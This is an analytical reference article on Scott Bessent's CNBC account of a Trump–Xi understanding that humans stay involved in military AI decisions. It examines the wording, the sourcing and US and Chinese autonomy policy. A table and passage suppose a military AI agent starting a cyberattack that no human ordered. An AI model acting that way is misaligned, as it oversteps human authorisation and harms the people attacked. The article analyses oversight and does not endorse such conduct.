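# Scott Bessent's CNBC account of a Trump–Xi understanding on military AI

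## The Shenzhen talks, Scott Bessent and the term "super intelligence"

On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in the military decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) makes, and to allow AI no autonomy in "major military actions". The claim rests on his spoken account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, China, the day before.

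Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to a Reuters report of the interview carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Understanding" is a safer word than "agreement" because it does not imply that anybody signed or published a text.

### The talks of 19 November

Trump was in Shenzhen for the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, which China hosted on 18 and 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he and Xi met for about an hour on the second day. It was their third meeting of the year, after Trump's trip to Beijing in May and Xi's to Washington in September, and a fourth was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. On 10 November, Bessent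 told an audience in New York that the two countries' leaders had never before met face to face so often in one year, according to *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Trump and Xi had met eight weeks earlier and expected to meet again within a month, so they could still put in writing in Miami a point they had settled only verbally in November.

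Trade was expected to top the agenda. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new Board of Trade is supposed to work out tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Trump said in his opening remarks that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", and he also brought up Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. There was also a new dispute over technology, because the US Commerce Department had moved on the Monday of that week to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi raised Taiwan and the safety risks of AI.

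That is a lot to cover in an hour. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the business side of the summit, told Ng that farm trade was fairly easy to move forward compared with AI and chip controls. Chen was talking about AI as a whole, not about weapons, so his remark isn't evidence against Bessent's account, but it suggests that he expected slow progress on AI.

Trump and Xi also met with Vladimir Putin that day for more than an hour. It was the first three-way meeting between the countries' leaders, and they discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to the Associated Press story in BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). They reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to the summary in Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Both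 meetings took place in Shenzhen and accounts of both mention weapons, but Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi alone.

### Why a Treasury secretary was speaking about weapons

The US Treasury deals with taxes, debt and sanctions, and does not command forces or write rules for weapons. Bessent's standing on military AI comes from his work on China, which began with trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the Geneva trade talks of May 2025 named him and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as the Americans who would continue the talks with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier.

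By September 2026 AI had joined trade on that agenda. Bessent said in *Scoop*, an exclusive by Curi and Caputo (2026), that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China. A few days later he spent a weekend in talks with Chinese officials, which he called "very successful" (CNA, 2026, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that he concentrated on what became the AI incident channel, a direct line for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Trump and Xi agreed within the week to the channel and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

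Bessent was therefore discussing his own portfolio when he talked about AI and China in November. In the New York speech, he said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the quoted passage, he mentioned that aim alongside testing new models before release, not alongside weapons.

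This history cuts both ways. Bessent knew the subject and had negotiated part of it himself. He also had a stake in its success, and ten days before the interview he had told the public to expect progress on human control. Somebody in that position might hear a friendly general remark from Xi as an agreement. (Nothing shows that he did.)

Was he in the room? At least for the part that the cameras showed, yes. Life.ru's *Рубио, Бессент и Ван И за одним столом* (2026), from a Russian tabloid site, takes the seating from the broadcast of the meeting: Bessent sat on Trump's side of the table with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Greer was there as well, with the White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller, and the US ambassador to China, David Perdue. A second Russian outlet, in AiF's *Раскрыты имена чиновников, сопровождавших Трампа на встрече с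 Си Цзиньпином* (2026), also puts Rubio, Bessent and Lutnick at the meeting. (The picture on the Life.ru article is no help, because the editors made it with ChatGPT.)

Broadcasts of such meetings usually stop after the opening remarks, and neither outlet reported who stayed for the closed part. It is therefore unclear whether Bessent himself heard Trump and Xi agree on military AI or a colleague told him afterwards. He told CNBC that the two presidents had not discussed the spying allegations around Nvidia's former chief executive, which suggests he sat through the whole meeting, though a well-briefed official could have said the same.

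On the Chinese side of the table, Life.ru placed the foreign minister, Wang Yi, the senior party official Cai Qi, and He Lifeng. The list includes no defence minister or general from either country. It may be incomplete, and two presidents can agree on a principle without a defence official present. But if the list is complete, the officials who would have to turn such a principle into orders for the armed forces were not at the table.

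### "Super intelligence"

In the sentence that made the news, Bessent said "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz reported that late on 25 September, after the Washington summit, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the United States and China had agreed to use the new name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound "fake". He has said that all US documents will switch to the "much more accurate" term, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

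China probably did not adopt the name. *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents the White House announcement alongside Xi's remarks in Washington on 24 September. In those remarks Xi uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for "artificial intelligence", as does Trump in the Chinese translation of his reply. This is weak evidence, because the remarks came a day before the fact sheet. Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen talks is better evidence, because it came out almost eight weeks later and in it Xi still refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)".

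The White House announced that China had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese state's English account of the leaders' next meeting still used the old term. A name is one of the easiest things for two governments to agree on, so even this small discrepancy bears on how to treat an American official's account of what Xi has accepted.

The new name is also easy to confuse with "superintelligence", which researchers have long used for a system far beyond human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. A reader with that meaning in mind would think that Trump and Xi had made a rule for a future machine that does not cover today's military software. As the administration uses the term, a program that picks out a truck in drone footage already counts as SI. Spelling does not distinguish the two meanings either, since The Straits Times, in its report of Bessent's New York speech,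 printed the name of the US–China dialogue with the researchers' one-word spelling, "superintelligence". When a member of this administration says "SI", the sensible reading is simply "AI".

### A human in the loop or on the loop

People who debate military AI use specific terms for human control. In the sentences Reuters quoted, Bessent used one of them, "autonomous", without defining it, and his remarks are hard to judge without the others.

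An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a *human on the loop*, the system attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.

A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can have a sailor in the loop or on the loop. With a sailor in the loop, the gun's computer tracks the missile and aims, then waits for the sailor to press the button. With a sailor on the loop, the gun fires as soon as the computer classes the missile as a threat. The sailor can only call it off, and there may not be time to do so when the missile is a few seconds away. Both arrangements involve a person, but only the second makes the gun an autonomous weapon system by the definition above. A navy could therefore meet the demand that "humans should be involved"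 while failing the demand that "the machine should not be autonomous."

### Who controls the wording

Governments produce several kinds of records after a summit, which differ in who chose the wording and whether the other side has accepted it. None of the relevant records here is a treaty.

A *joint statement* carries the most weight. Both governments negotiate and publish the text, so neither can easily disown any of it later. The United States and China rarely issue them. After the Geneva talks of May 2025, the White House boasted in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) of "the first joint statement on trade in many years" with China.

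A *fact sheet*, by contrast, is a list of what a meeting achieved, written by White House officials for an American audience. The one on Geneva has "a Historic Trade Win for the United States" in its title, which no Chinese negotiator would have signed. Officials also choose what to leave out. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* points out that the fact sheet on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing didn't mention Taiwan, although the subject had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks. An item in a fact sheet is good evidence of what the White House wants to claim, but weaker evidence of what China accepted. The leaders may also have discussed subjects that the fact sheet omits.

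A *readout* is one government's own written summary of a meeting. The other government does not negotiate the text, even the parts that report its own leader's words. In Xinhua's Shenzhen report, which the Chinese government put on its website, Trump says that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". He may have said exactly that, but Chinese officials and journalists chose the sentence and did not need American approval.

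An interview with an official is even further from an agreed text. Nobody on the Chinese side saw Bessent's answers before he gave them, and probably few people on the American side did. He was speaking off the cuff about several subjects, on television, the day after a long trip. But his account is much stronger than an anonymous leak, because he is a cabinet member who spoke on camera under his own name, and reporters can ask him about it again.

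CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributed the September announcement of the incident channel to both governments. When two governments separately announce the same thing, a reader can be nearly as confident that both accepted it, at least in outline, as with a joint statement. The most valuable support for a claim that an American official made in an interview would be a Chinese text to the same effect.

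## What Bessent said on CNBC

Bessent gave the interview on Friday 20 November, soon after he got back from Shenzhen. A Hong Kong financial report, now財經's *貝桑:習特會未談及黃仁勳 H200晶片仍可售華*, names Sara Eisen as the CNBC host who questioned him. EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Was Not Mentioned in Latest Talks With China* (2026) puts the interview on "Squawk Box". But Eisen had interviewed him in August on a different CNBC programme, "Squawk on the Street", so EconoTimes may have the wrong show. (This matters only to somebody who goes looking for the tape.)

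CNBC's *Transcript* (2026) is an unofficial text of that August interview, with links to the video. The network doesn't seem to have published one in November, so the wording most people have read comes from Reuters. Military Times, which ran the same story as AsiaOne, credits the report to David Lawder and Doina Chiacu.

### The sentences about military AI

Reuters quoted Bessent twice. He called it "very important" that Trump and Xi had agreed on the principle that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not define "involved", "autonomous" or "major", although what the principle would require depends heavily on all three.

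The "I think" that opens the first quotation introduces Bessent's opinion of how important the agreement was. He took its existence for granted. He mentioned it only in passing, and in the words Reuters printed he did not explain whether Trump or Xi proposed it, or whether Xi explicitly agreed or just did not object.

Bessent said that the two presidents "agreed that" humans should be involved, but he did not repeat "that" before the part about autonomy. The second part most naturally reads as something else Trump and Xi agreed on, but it could be Bessent's own opinion. Reuters reported only the first part in its opening sentence, as what the presidents had agreed. The later quotation slightly supports the natural reading, because Bessent again attributed a limit on "major" operations to both sides, although without the word "autonomous". So even if we take everything Bessent said at face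 value, the evidence that Xi accepted some human role is slightly better than the evidence that he accepted a ban on autonomy as such.

In the later quotation, Bessent said that competition has no bearing "when it says that both sides agree" on the point. "It" could refer to a document that the public hasn't seen. More likely, he was speaking loosely on live television, since he named no document and Reuters reported none.

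He also changed "agreed" in the first quotation to "agree" in the later one. "Agreed" describes something the two presidents did at a particular meeting, while "agree" describes a view the two governments share and could have held before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Do the published versions differ?

Published copies of the story differ, but hardly at all on military AI. At 12:51 p.m. Washington time on the day of the interview, the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 posted an early copy of the story that AsiaOne later carried. In that copy, Bessent speaks of military decisions that "SI make makes". In AsiaOne's version, published about thirteen hours later, this had been corrected to "SI makes".

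Bessent meant "makes". A Reuters reporter may have mistyped the word, or Bessent may have stumbled and the reporter wrote down what he said. The second explanation is plausible because the corrected copy still has a similar stumble in a quotation about chips ("the and the remote access").

The White House's Rapid Response 47 account, which posts clips of administration officials on social media, posted this part of the interview with slightly different wording. The only difference that might seem to matter is whether "the" appears before "SI". Reuters has "SI" in the first half of the first quotation and "the SI" in the second. "The SI" almost certainly doesn't refer to a particular system that Trump and Xi had discussed, because Bessent often says "the SI" the way other people say "the internet". *Sunday Talks* (sundance, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, reproduces much of his CBS interview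 from two days later, using CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). In that interview he says that banks are patching their security systems "because of the SI", and later that "the SI is very fungible".

The only variation in the quotations that changes the meaning concerns chip exports, not military AI. Reuters quoted Bessent as saying "I think we are going to see that" the right restrictions on chip exports are in place. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) starts the same remark at "The proper chip restrictions are in place". Unless he said it twice, an editor cut the opening words and so turned a prediction into a statement of fact. A reader who saw only the PBS version would have had no way to notice.

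### The question about the AI race

Bessent's later sentence on military operations was a reply to the interviewer, who had asked how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the AI race.

According to Reuters, Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect what the United States and China had agreed on military use. He saw no conflict between wanting American labs to stay ahead and wanting no major operation to start without a person.

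This answer is reasonable as far as it goes. Requiring an officer to give the order doesn't reduce the chips available to a country's AI labs or slow their training runs, so a lab there can still build the most capable model in the world.

But Bessent did not address a harder version of the question in the sentences Reuters printed. Armies also compete on speed. If one side's software can attack as soon as it finds a target, while the other's has to wait for a person, the second side is at a disadvantage during a fight. Each side would also have reason to suspect that the other had secretly stopped waiting. Commanders usually prepare large operations well in advance, so one more human approval before the launch would hardly slow them down, but requiring approval for the thousands of quick decisions that follow might put them at a serious disadvantage. So Bessent's claim that the two matters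 are separate is strongest for the case he named, the launch of a major operation, and gets weaker as the decisions get smaller and faster.

In the same part of the interview, he said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. He had made the same charge on 12 November at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his remarks there. He told the audience that somebody had switched off the refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores, and said, "That was a Chinese model." He said such models were dangerous because they lack guardrails.

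Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University in China, objected in Yin's article that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. Bessent alleged that Iran had used Chinese AI, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026). The French authorities had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard three days before the speech, which is consistent with his allegation but doesn't support the claim that the AI was Chinese. Chinese state media denied that claim, and as of 13 November nobody had independently substantiated it.

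Global Times has an obvious interest here, but Hu's complaint is fair. Bessent made a flat factual claim about China and AI without showing the public how he knew it, and eight days later he did the same on CNBC about a different subject. The CNBC claim is less shaky, because an official can learn what Trump and Xi said to each other by being there or asking someone who was, while he has to rely on other people's forensic work to know which model an Iranian hacker used.

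Bessent's charge about "dangerous" models also makes it less likely that he made the military claim merely to be polite about China after a friendly summit, since in the same answer he accused Beijing of supplying the tools for cyberattacks. He may well have wanted to make Trump's trip look good, though.

### Chips, trade and the achievements of the trip

Most of Reuters' report on the interview covered other subjects, including the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Bessent said it remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, after Trump had taken a "very firm line". He said Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was "probably many years behind". According to now財經, Eisen pointed out that Nvidia had said it had stopped selling the H200 to China. Bessent replied that he did not expect the policy to change.

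The other half of Bessent's remark about restrictions concerned "remote access", in which a Chinese company that can't import the best chips pays to use them in a data centre in a third country. That week's new Commerce Department measures also covered such data centres. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and Lutnick at Commerce over chip limits, but on CNBC he played them down, saying everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions."

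The interviewer also asked whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, had come up. Bessent said "no" and did not elaborate, according to now財經. Reuters took the answer to be about the meeting between Trump and Xi, while now財經 and EconoTimes took it to be more broadly about the administration's latest talks with China. On the broader reading, the answer is a weaker hint that Bessent sat through the whole meeting.

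On trade, he said that Trump and Xi had a "robust discussion" but gave no specifics. This was to be expected, since administration officials had said before the trip that there would be no announcements on the Board of Trade. Tariff decisions now seemed to be left for the Miami summit, which Bessent said he was approaching with "a very realistic point of view."

Bessent ranked the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements, according to Reuters, whose paraphrase may be stronger or weaker than what he said. With trade results ruled out beforehand, he had little else to show from the Trump–Xi meeting, which gave him a reason to talk up the understanding. He would have had the same reason to mention it if it was as firm as he said, so the ranking is poor evidence of how firm it was.

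### From "Bessent says" to "Trump and Xi agreed"

Reuters attributed the claim to Bessent in its headline ("Bessent says") and in the first sentence of its story. But the paraphrase in that sentence changed what he said, from decisions that the AI *makes* to military decisions that "use" AI.

The second is much broader. When an officer reads an AI-written digest of intelligence reports and then orders a patrol, the decision uses AI, but the officer makes it. Nobody could break a rule requiring human involvement in decisions like this, because a person is already making them. Bessent was talking about decisions made by the machine, which such a rule would restrict.

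Reuters also wrote that the agreement required human involvement "and other safeguards". The only safeguards in the quoted sentences are human involvement and the limit on autonomy. Bessent may have listed more on air, or the phrase may be a loose summary, perhaps influenced by the "joint guardrails" Trump talked about.

Other outlets then made the claim even less precise. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) went online in Pakistan at 12:43 p.m. Washington time, a few minutes before the copy on bdnews24. Its headline is the same as Reuters' except that "Here's why" replaces "Bessent says". The article attributes the claim to Bessent but never mentions CNBC or a television interview. It also changes Reuters' "human involvement" to "human oversight".

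A week later the attribution was weaker still. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 28 November, uses its title as its social media headline, with no mention of Bessent. The accompanying summary reads "Humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions". The Apple News version attributes the claim to the "US government" and says only that Trump and Xi "both believe" it. In the page's own title, the two agree that AI shouldn't launch "major military strikes on its own", but "neither side has explained how it will actually work". That caveat is the most useful part of these headlines, and it is missing from the social media version.

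The differences between these phrases matter in a debate about weapons. "Oversight" suggests a human on the loop, while TechRadar's summary puts one in the loop. Both outlets started from Bessent's vague "involved", but the first moved towards a weak rule and the second towards a strong one. "In charge" is vaguer than either but sounds the most reassuring. Bessent used none of these phrases in the sentences that Reuters quoted.

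At the end of November, the news was on sites in Singapore, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, but most of those pages go back to one Reuters story and so don't confirm it independently. We can sometimes prove the copying from shared mistakes, because two writers rarely make the same odd slip independently. The News International has "SI make makes", so its writer almost certainly took the sentence from Reuters' early copy and not from the broadcast.

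Some outlets may have gone back to the broadcast themselves. PBS and EconoTimes built their headlines on chips and on Huang, and now財經 did not mention military AI at all. (Nvidia was the bigger story that week for a financial newsroom, so the omission doesn't suggest that Bessent's claim was false.) But even a hundred reporters who had each listened to the tape could confirm only that Bessent made the claim, which nobody disputes. They would all still be relying on him for whether it was true. If Xi had only nodded along to a general remark and Bessent had taken this for an agreement, the articles would read the same, so the number of reports can't help us decide whether he was right.

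Bessent's account depends on how well he knew what the two presidents had settled, and his CBS interview offers some evidence. Margaret Brennan asked him about Trump's announcement that American companies could not build data centres abroad. According to the copy by sundance, he said, "I haven't spoken to the president about that," and then explained what Trump was worried about anyway. The sentences Reuters quoted on military AI contain no such admission, which counts slightly in his favour. But he was evidently willing to speak for Trump on television without checking with him first.

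## What his wording rules out and what it leaves open

Bessent described the understanding in three ways in one interview, and each version would forbid different things. Military orders based on his words would therefore differ depending on which version an official used.

### Three possible rules

With a label for each, the three versions come to this:

- The *involvement rule*: a human must always be involved in any military decision that SI makes.
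- The *autonomy rule*: SI must not be autonomous in major military actions.
- The *launch rule*: nobody may launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The involvement rule has by far the widest scope. "Always" and "any" allow no exceptions, and many military decisions don't involve force. Read literally, the rule covers a program that reorders spare parts for a tank battalion. Bessent surely didn't mean that an officer must approve every part, but he didn't say which decisions are too minor for the rule, so whoever drafted the order would have to decide that.

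The involvement rule requires little, since a person only has to be "involved". The autonomy rule applies to fewer cases but requires more. A weapon can satisfy the involvement rule and break the autonomy rule, as the ship's gun does when a sailor only watches it. The reverse can happen when a machine carries out a strike too small to count as "major" without any human involvement.

The launch rule is the weakest of the three. It applies only to the start of major operations, and it doesn't mention AI. A government that kept either of the other rules would almost automatically keep this one too. It is hard to think of a major operation in history that broke it, because presidents and generals order invasions and bombing campaigns themselves. Under this rule, once somebody has given the order, drones could find and attack targets for weeks without anyone approving any of the attacks.

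Bessent may have meant the launch rule only as shorthand for what he had already said. Or Trump and Xi may have agreed on something like the launch rule, and his first sentence broadened it. His words fit both readings. The autonomy rule would constrain armies the most, but it is also the part he least clearly attributed to the two presidents.

### Involved, major, autonomous, SI

"Involved" could mean that a person approves each attack, that he supervises and can stop it, or that he is merely told about it, which is what most people mean when they ask a colleague to keep them in the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the Pentagon's use of AI, cites a definition of weapons with a human *out of the loop* as robots that can select targets and use force "without any human input or interaction". If "involved" means only the opposite of that, a person who just switches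 the machine on would count as involved.

Bessent mentioned involvement but not control, whereas British military doctrine treats involvement as a means to control. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education, the doctrine calls for "meaningful human control", which commanders achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement".

His phrase "decisions that SI makes" hints at one of the weaker meanings. If a person had to approve every attack, the AI would only make recommendations, and the person would decide. A human being "involved" in decisions that the AI makes sounds more like supervision. But he was speaking on live television and probably didn't choose his verbs that carefully.

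"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths, the rank of the officer who has to authorise the action, or its political consequences. An attack by a single drone that kills a head of state is tiny in the number of weapons used but enormous in its political consequences.

The autonomy rule would also exempt most of a modern air war if it applied to each drone separately, because a single drone strike is a minor action even when the campaign is clearly a major one. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. In October 2025, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

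Even American specialists disagree about what "autonomous" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on a meaning for "autonomous weapons". A cruise missile that flies itself for an hour is autonomous in everyday English, but not by the definition people usually apply to weapons, because a person picked the target before launch.

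"SI" is the easiest of the four, since the administration uses it for all AI. Older automatic weapons are still a borderline case, because they follow fixed instructions and learn nothing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, uses the definition of AI in US law. This covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set. The computer in an old anti-missile gun arguably fits that definition.

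### Five cases

The table below applies each rule to five cases. The verdicts are this reference's own analysis of Bessent's words, and neither government has said how it would treat such cases.

| Case | Involvement rule | Autonomy rule | Launch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human orders an attack and drones then choose the targets | Allows it if the order counts as involvement in every later choice | Forbids it if the attack is major | Allows it |
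| A missile defence fires automatically while its crew watches | Allows it if watching counts as involvement | Forbids it only if an interception is a major action | Allows it |
| An officer approves an AI-made plan within seconds | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| A military AI agent starts a cyberattack that no human ordered | Forbids it | Forbids it if the attack is major | Forbids it if the attack is a major operation |
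| A single drone makes a small strike that no human ordered | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |

In the first case, much depends on how the commander words the order. She has chosen the targets if she points to twelve trucks and lets the drones work out which of them hits which truck, but the drones choose if she tells them to destroy any armour they find in a valley before dark. Bondar and Mande argue that the important choices are moving from the drones to the software that commands them, which combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. They want the Pentagon to count such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Bessent's involvement rule would already cover it, because he spoke of decisions, not weapons.

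Navies would be least likely to accept a strict rule in missile defence. If twenty missiles arrived at once, a crew that had to approve each shot would lose the ship. It's hard to imagine either country accepting a rule against automatic interception, so if Trump and Xi did agree on anything like the autonomy rule, they almost certainly meant the word "major" to exclude missile defence.

All three rules allow the quick approval, and I'd expect nobody in either government to object to that reading.

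This is the biggest gap in the wording, because approval can mean very little. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a specialist says that ordinary attack planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI may weigh the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its plan. An officer with only a few seconds to review the plan can do little except trust it. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told the magazine that this use of AI "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". Both men were talking about American policy in general, not about the understanding.

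Task & Purpose, a military news site, cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces, with the help of AI, fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days of operations against Iran. That is about one target every three minutes. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so someone may have spent much longer than that on each target. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the same war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. Pentagon officials say a person always approves a strike. If someone approved this one, he did not catch the error.

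The cyberattack is the only case that the launch rule might forbid, depending on what "launched" means. Suppose an officer tells an AI agent to map an enemy's network, and the agent finds a weakness and shuts the network down. The officer started the task but not the attack, yet the officer's government could argue that a human was involved from the beginning.

A single drone that carries out a strike alone is mostly a case for the near future. Bondar and Mande write that one small drone strike in Ukraine usually takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. They judge that nobody has yet fielded such a drone, although Russia has come closest with the V2U. When these drones become common, only the involvement rule would apply to their small strikes.

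### What American policy already requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgment when she decides where and when to release a weapon, and then leave the choice of targets to the machine.

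The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and three have to approve them again before the forces receive them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including human-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not at people. American policy therefore specifically allows autonomous missile defences of this kind.

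The directive does not cover cyber operations. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern those. If Bessent meant "any military decisions" literally, his wording goes further than the directive by including decisions about cyberattacks.

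The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, as an article in Lawfare explains, and only specifies which ones need the extra review, though people often assume it bans autonomous weapons. The clearest difference between American policy and the autonomy rule is that the rule would forbid a kind of use, while the directive sets out how officials get permission.

In June 2026, a Defense Department official came much closer to what Bessent said, telling NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". "Critical operational decisions" is about as vague as "major military actions", and the two phrases could easily describe the same policy. The official also attributed this to Directive 3000.09, whose wording doesn't go that far. Bessent may have done something similar in November by presenting what American officials already said about their own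 forces as a new agreement with China.

It isn't clear whether the 2023 text of the directive was still in force when Trump met Xi. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered the secretary of war (the administration's other title for the defense secretary) to issue an updated version within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon issued the update, though it may have done so quietly.

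The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might look like. It calls for "controllable" AI, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop can do both, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve each attack.

Congress may define the standard more precisely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require human operators to be able to supervise these systems, intervene and take manual control. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee evidently sees no conflict between human judgment and a great deal of autonomy.

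### China's 2022 working paper

China set out its own definitions in a 2022 working paper submitted to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The paper separates "unacceptable" weapons, which China proposed to ban, from "acceptable" ones.

An unacceptable weapon has five features. It is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings in ways that extend its abilities beyond what humans expected. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, as long as it remains under human control, a person can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with the laws of war.

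On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, since it could attack his own troops and he couldn't switch it off. China would give up very little by agreeing to ban it.

The paper's idea of autonomy is also much narrower than the American one. Under the US directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In the Chinese paper, autonomy means that humans are absent from the entire process. If a commander orders drones to destroy any armour in a valley, the drones are autonomous under the American definition from the moment they start choosing targets, but arguably not under the Chinese one, because a human gave the order and can call them back.

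Trump and Xi could therefore both have sincerely said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions while accepting very different limits. American and Chinese experts have run into this kind of problem in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the experts found they needed parallel glossaries to understand exactly what the other side meant.

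The working paper is limited evidence because it is four years old and set out a UN negotiating position, not orders to the Chinese armed forces. Chinese commanders may work under stricter or looser rules that China has not published.

### Whether either country would have to change anything

On a loose reading of Bessent's words, the United States and China could both endorse the involvement rule or the launch rule without changing what they do. The Pentagon already says that a human is in the loop for critical decisions, and China already says that acceptable weapons stay under human control.

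A strict reading of the autonomy rule would require the United States to forbid some uses of weapons that its directive currently lets officials approve, and China to keep some of its "acceptable" weapons out of large operations. Neither would want to make its change first. Bondar and Mande report that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that roughly $54 billion was requested for it for the 2027 fiscal year.

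American plans don't seem to have slowed since the Shenzhen talks. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon was moving ahead with a new command for autonomous warfare. This doesn't contradict Bessent, because the command could still require a person to approve every major attack, and two weeks is very little time for a policy change to appear. But it fits a loose reading of Bessent's wording better than a strict one.

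Some Americans think China would have more to give up. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general, told Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Coffman was speaking about rival armies in general, and his quoted remarks include no evidence about any particular Chinese weapon. Even if he is right, using such a weapon is probably too small an act to count as a "major military action", so China could keep building it under the autonomy rule.

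### Checking a promise about software

One could object that even if Trump and Xi did agree on a strict rule, neither could tell whether the other was keeping it. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks exactly like one that doesn't. The US directive mentions weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so the difference may be a single setting that either military could change after an inspection.

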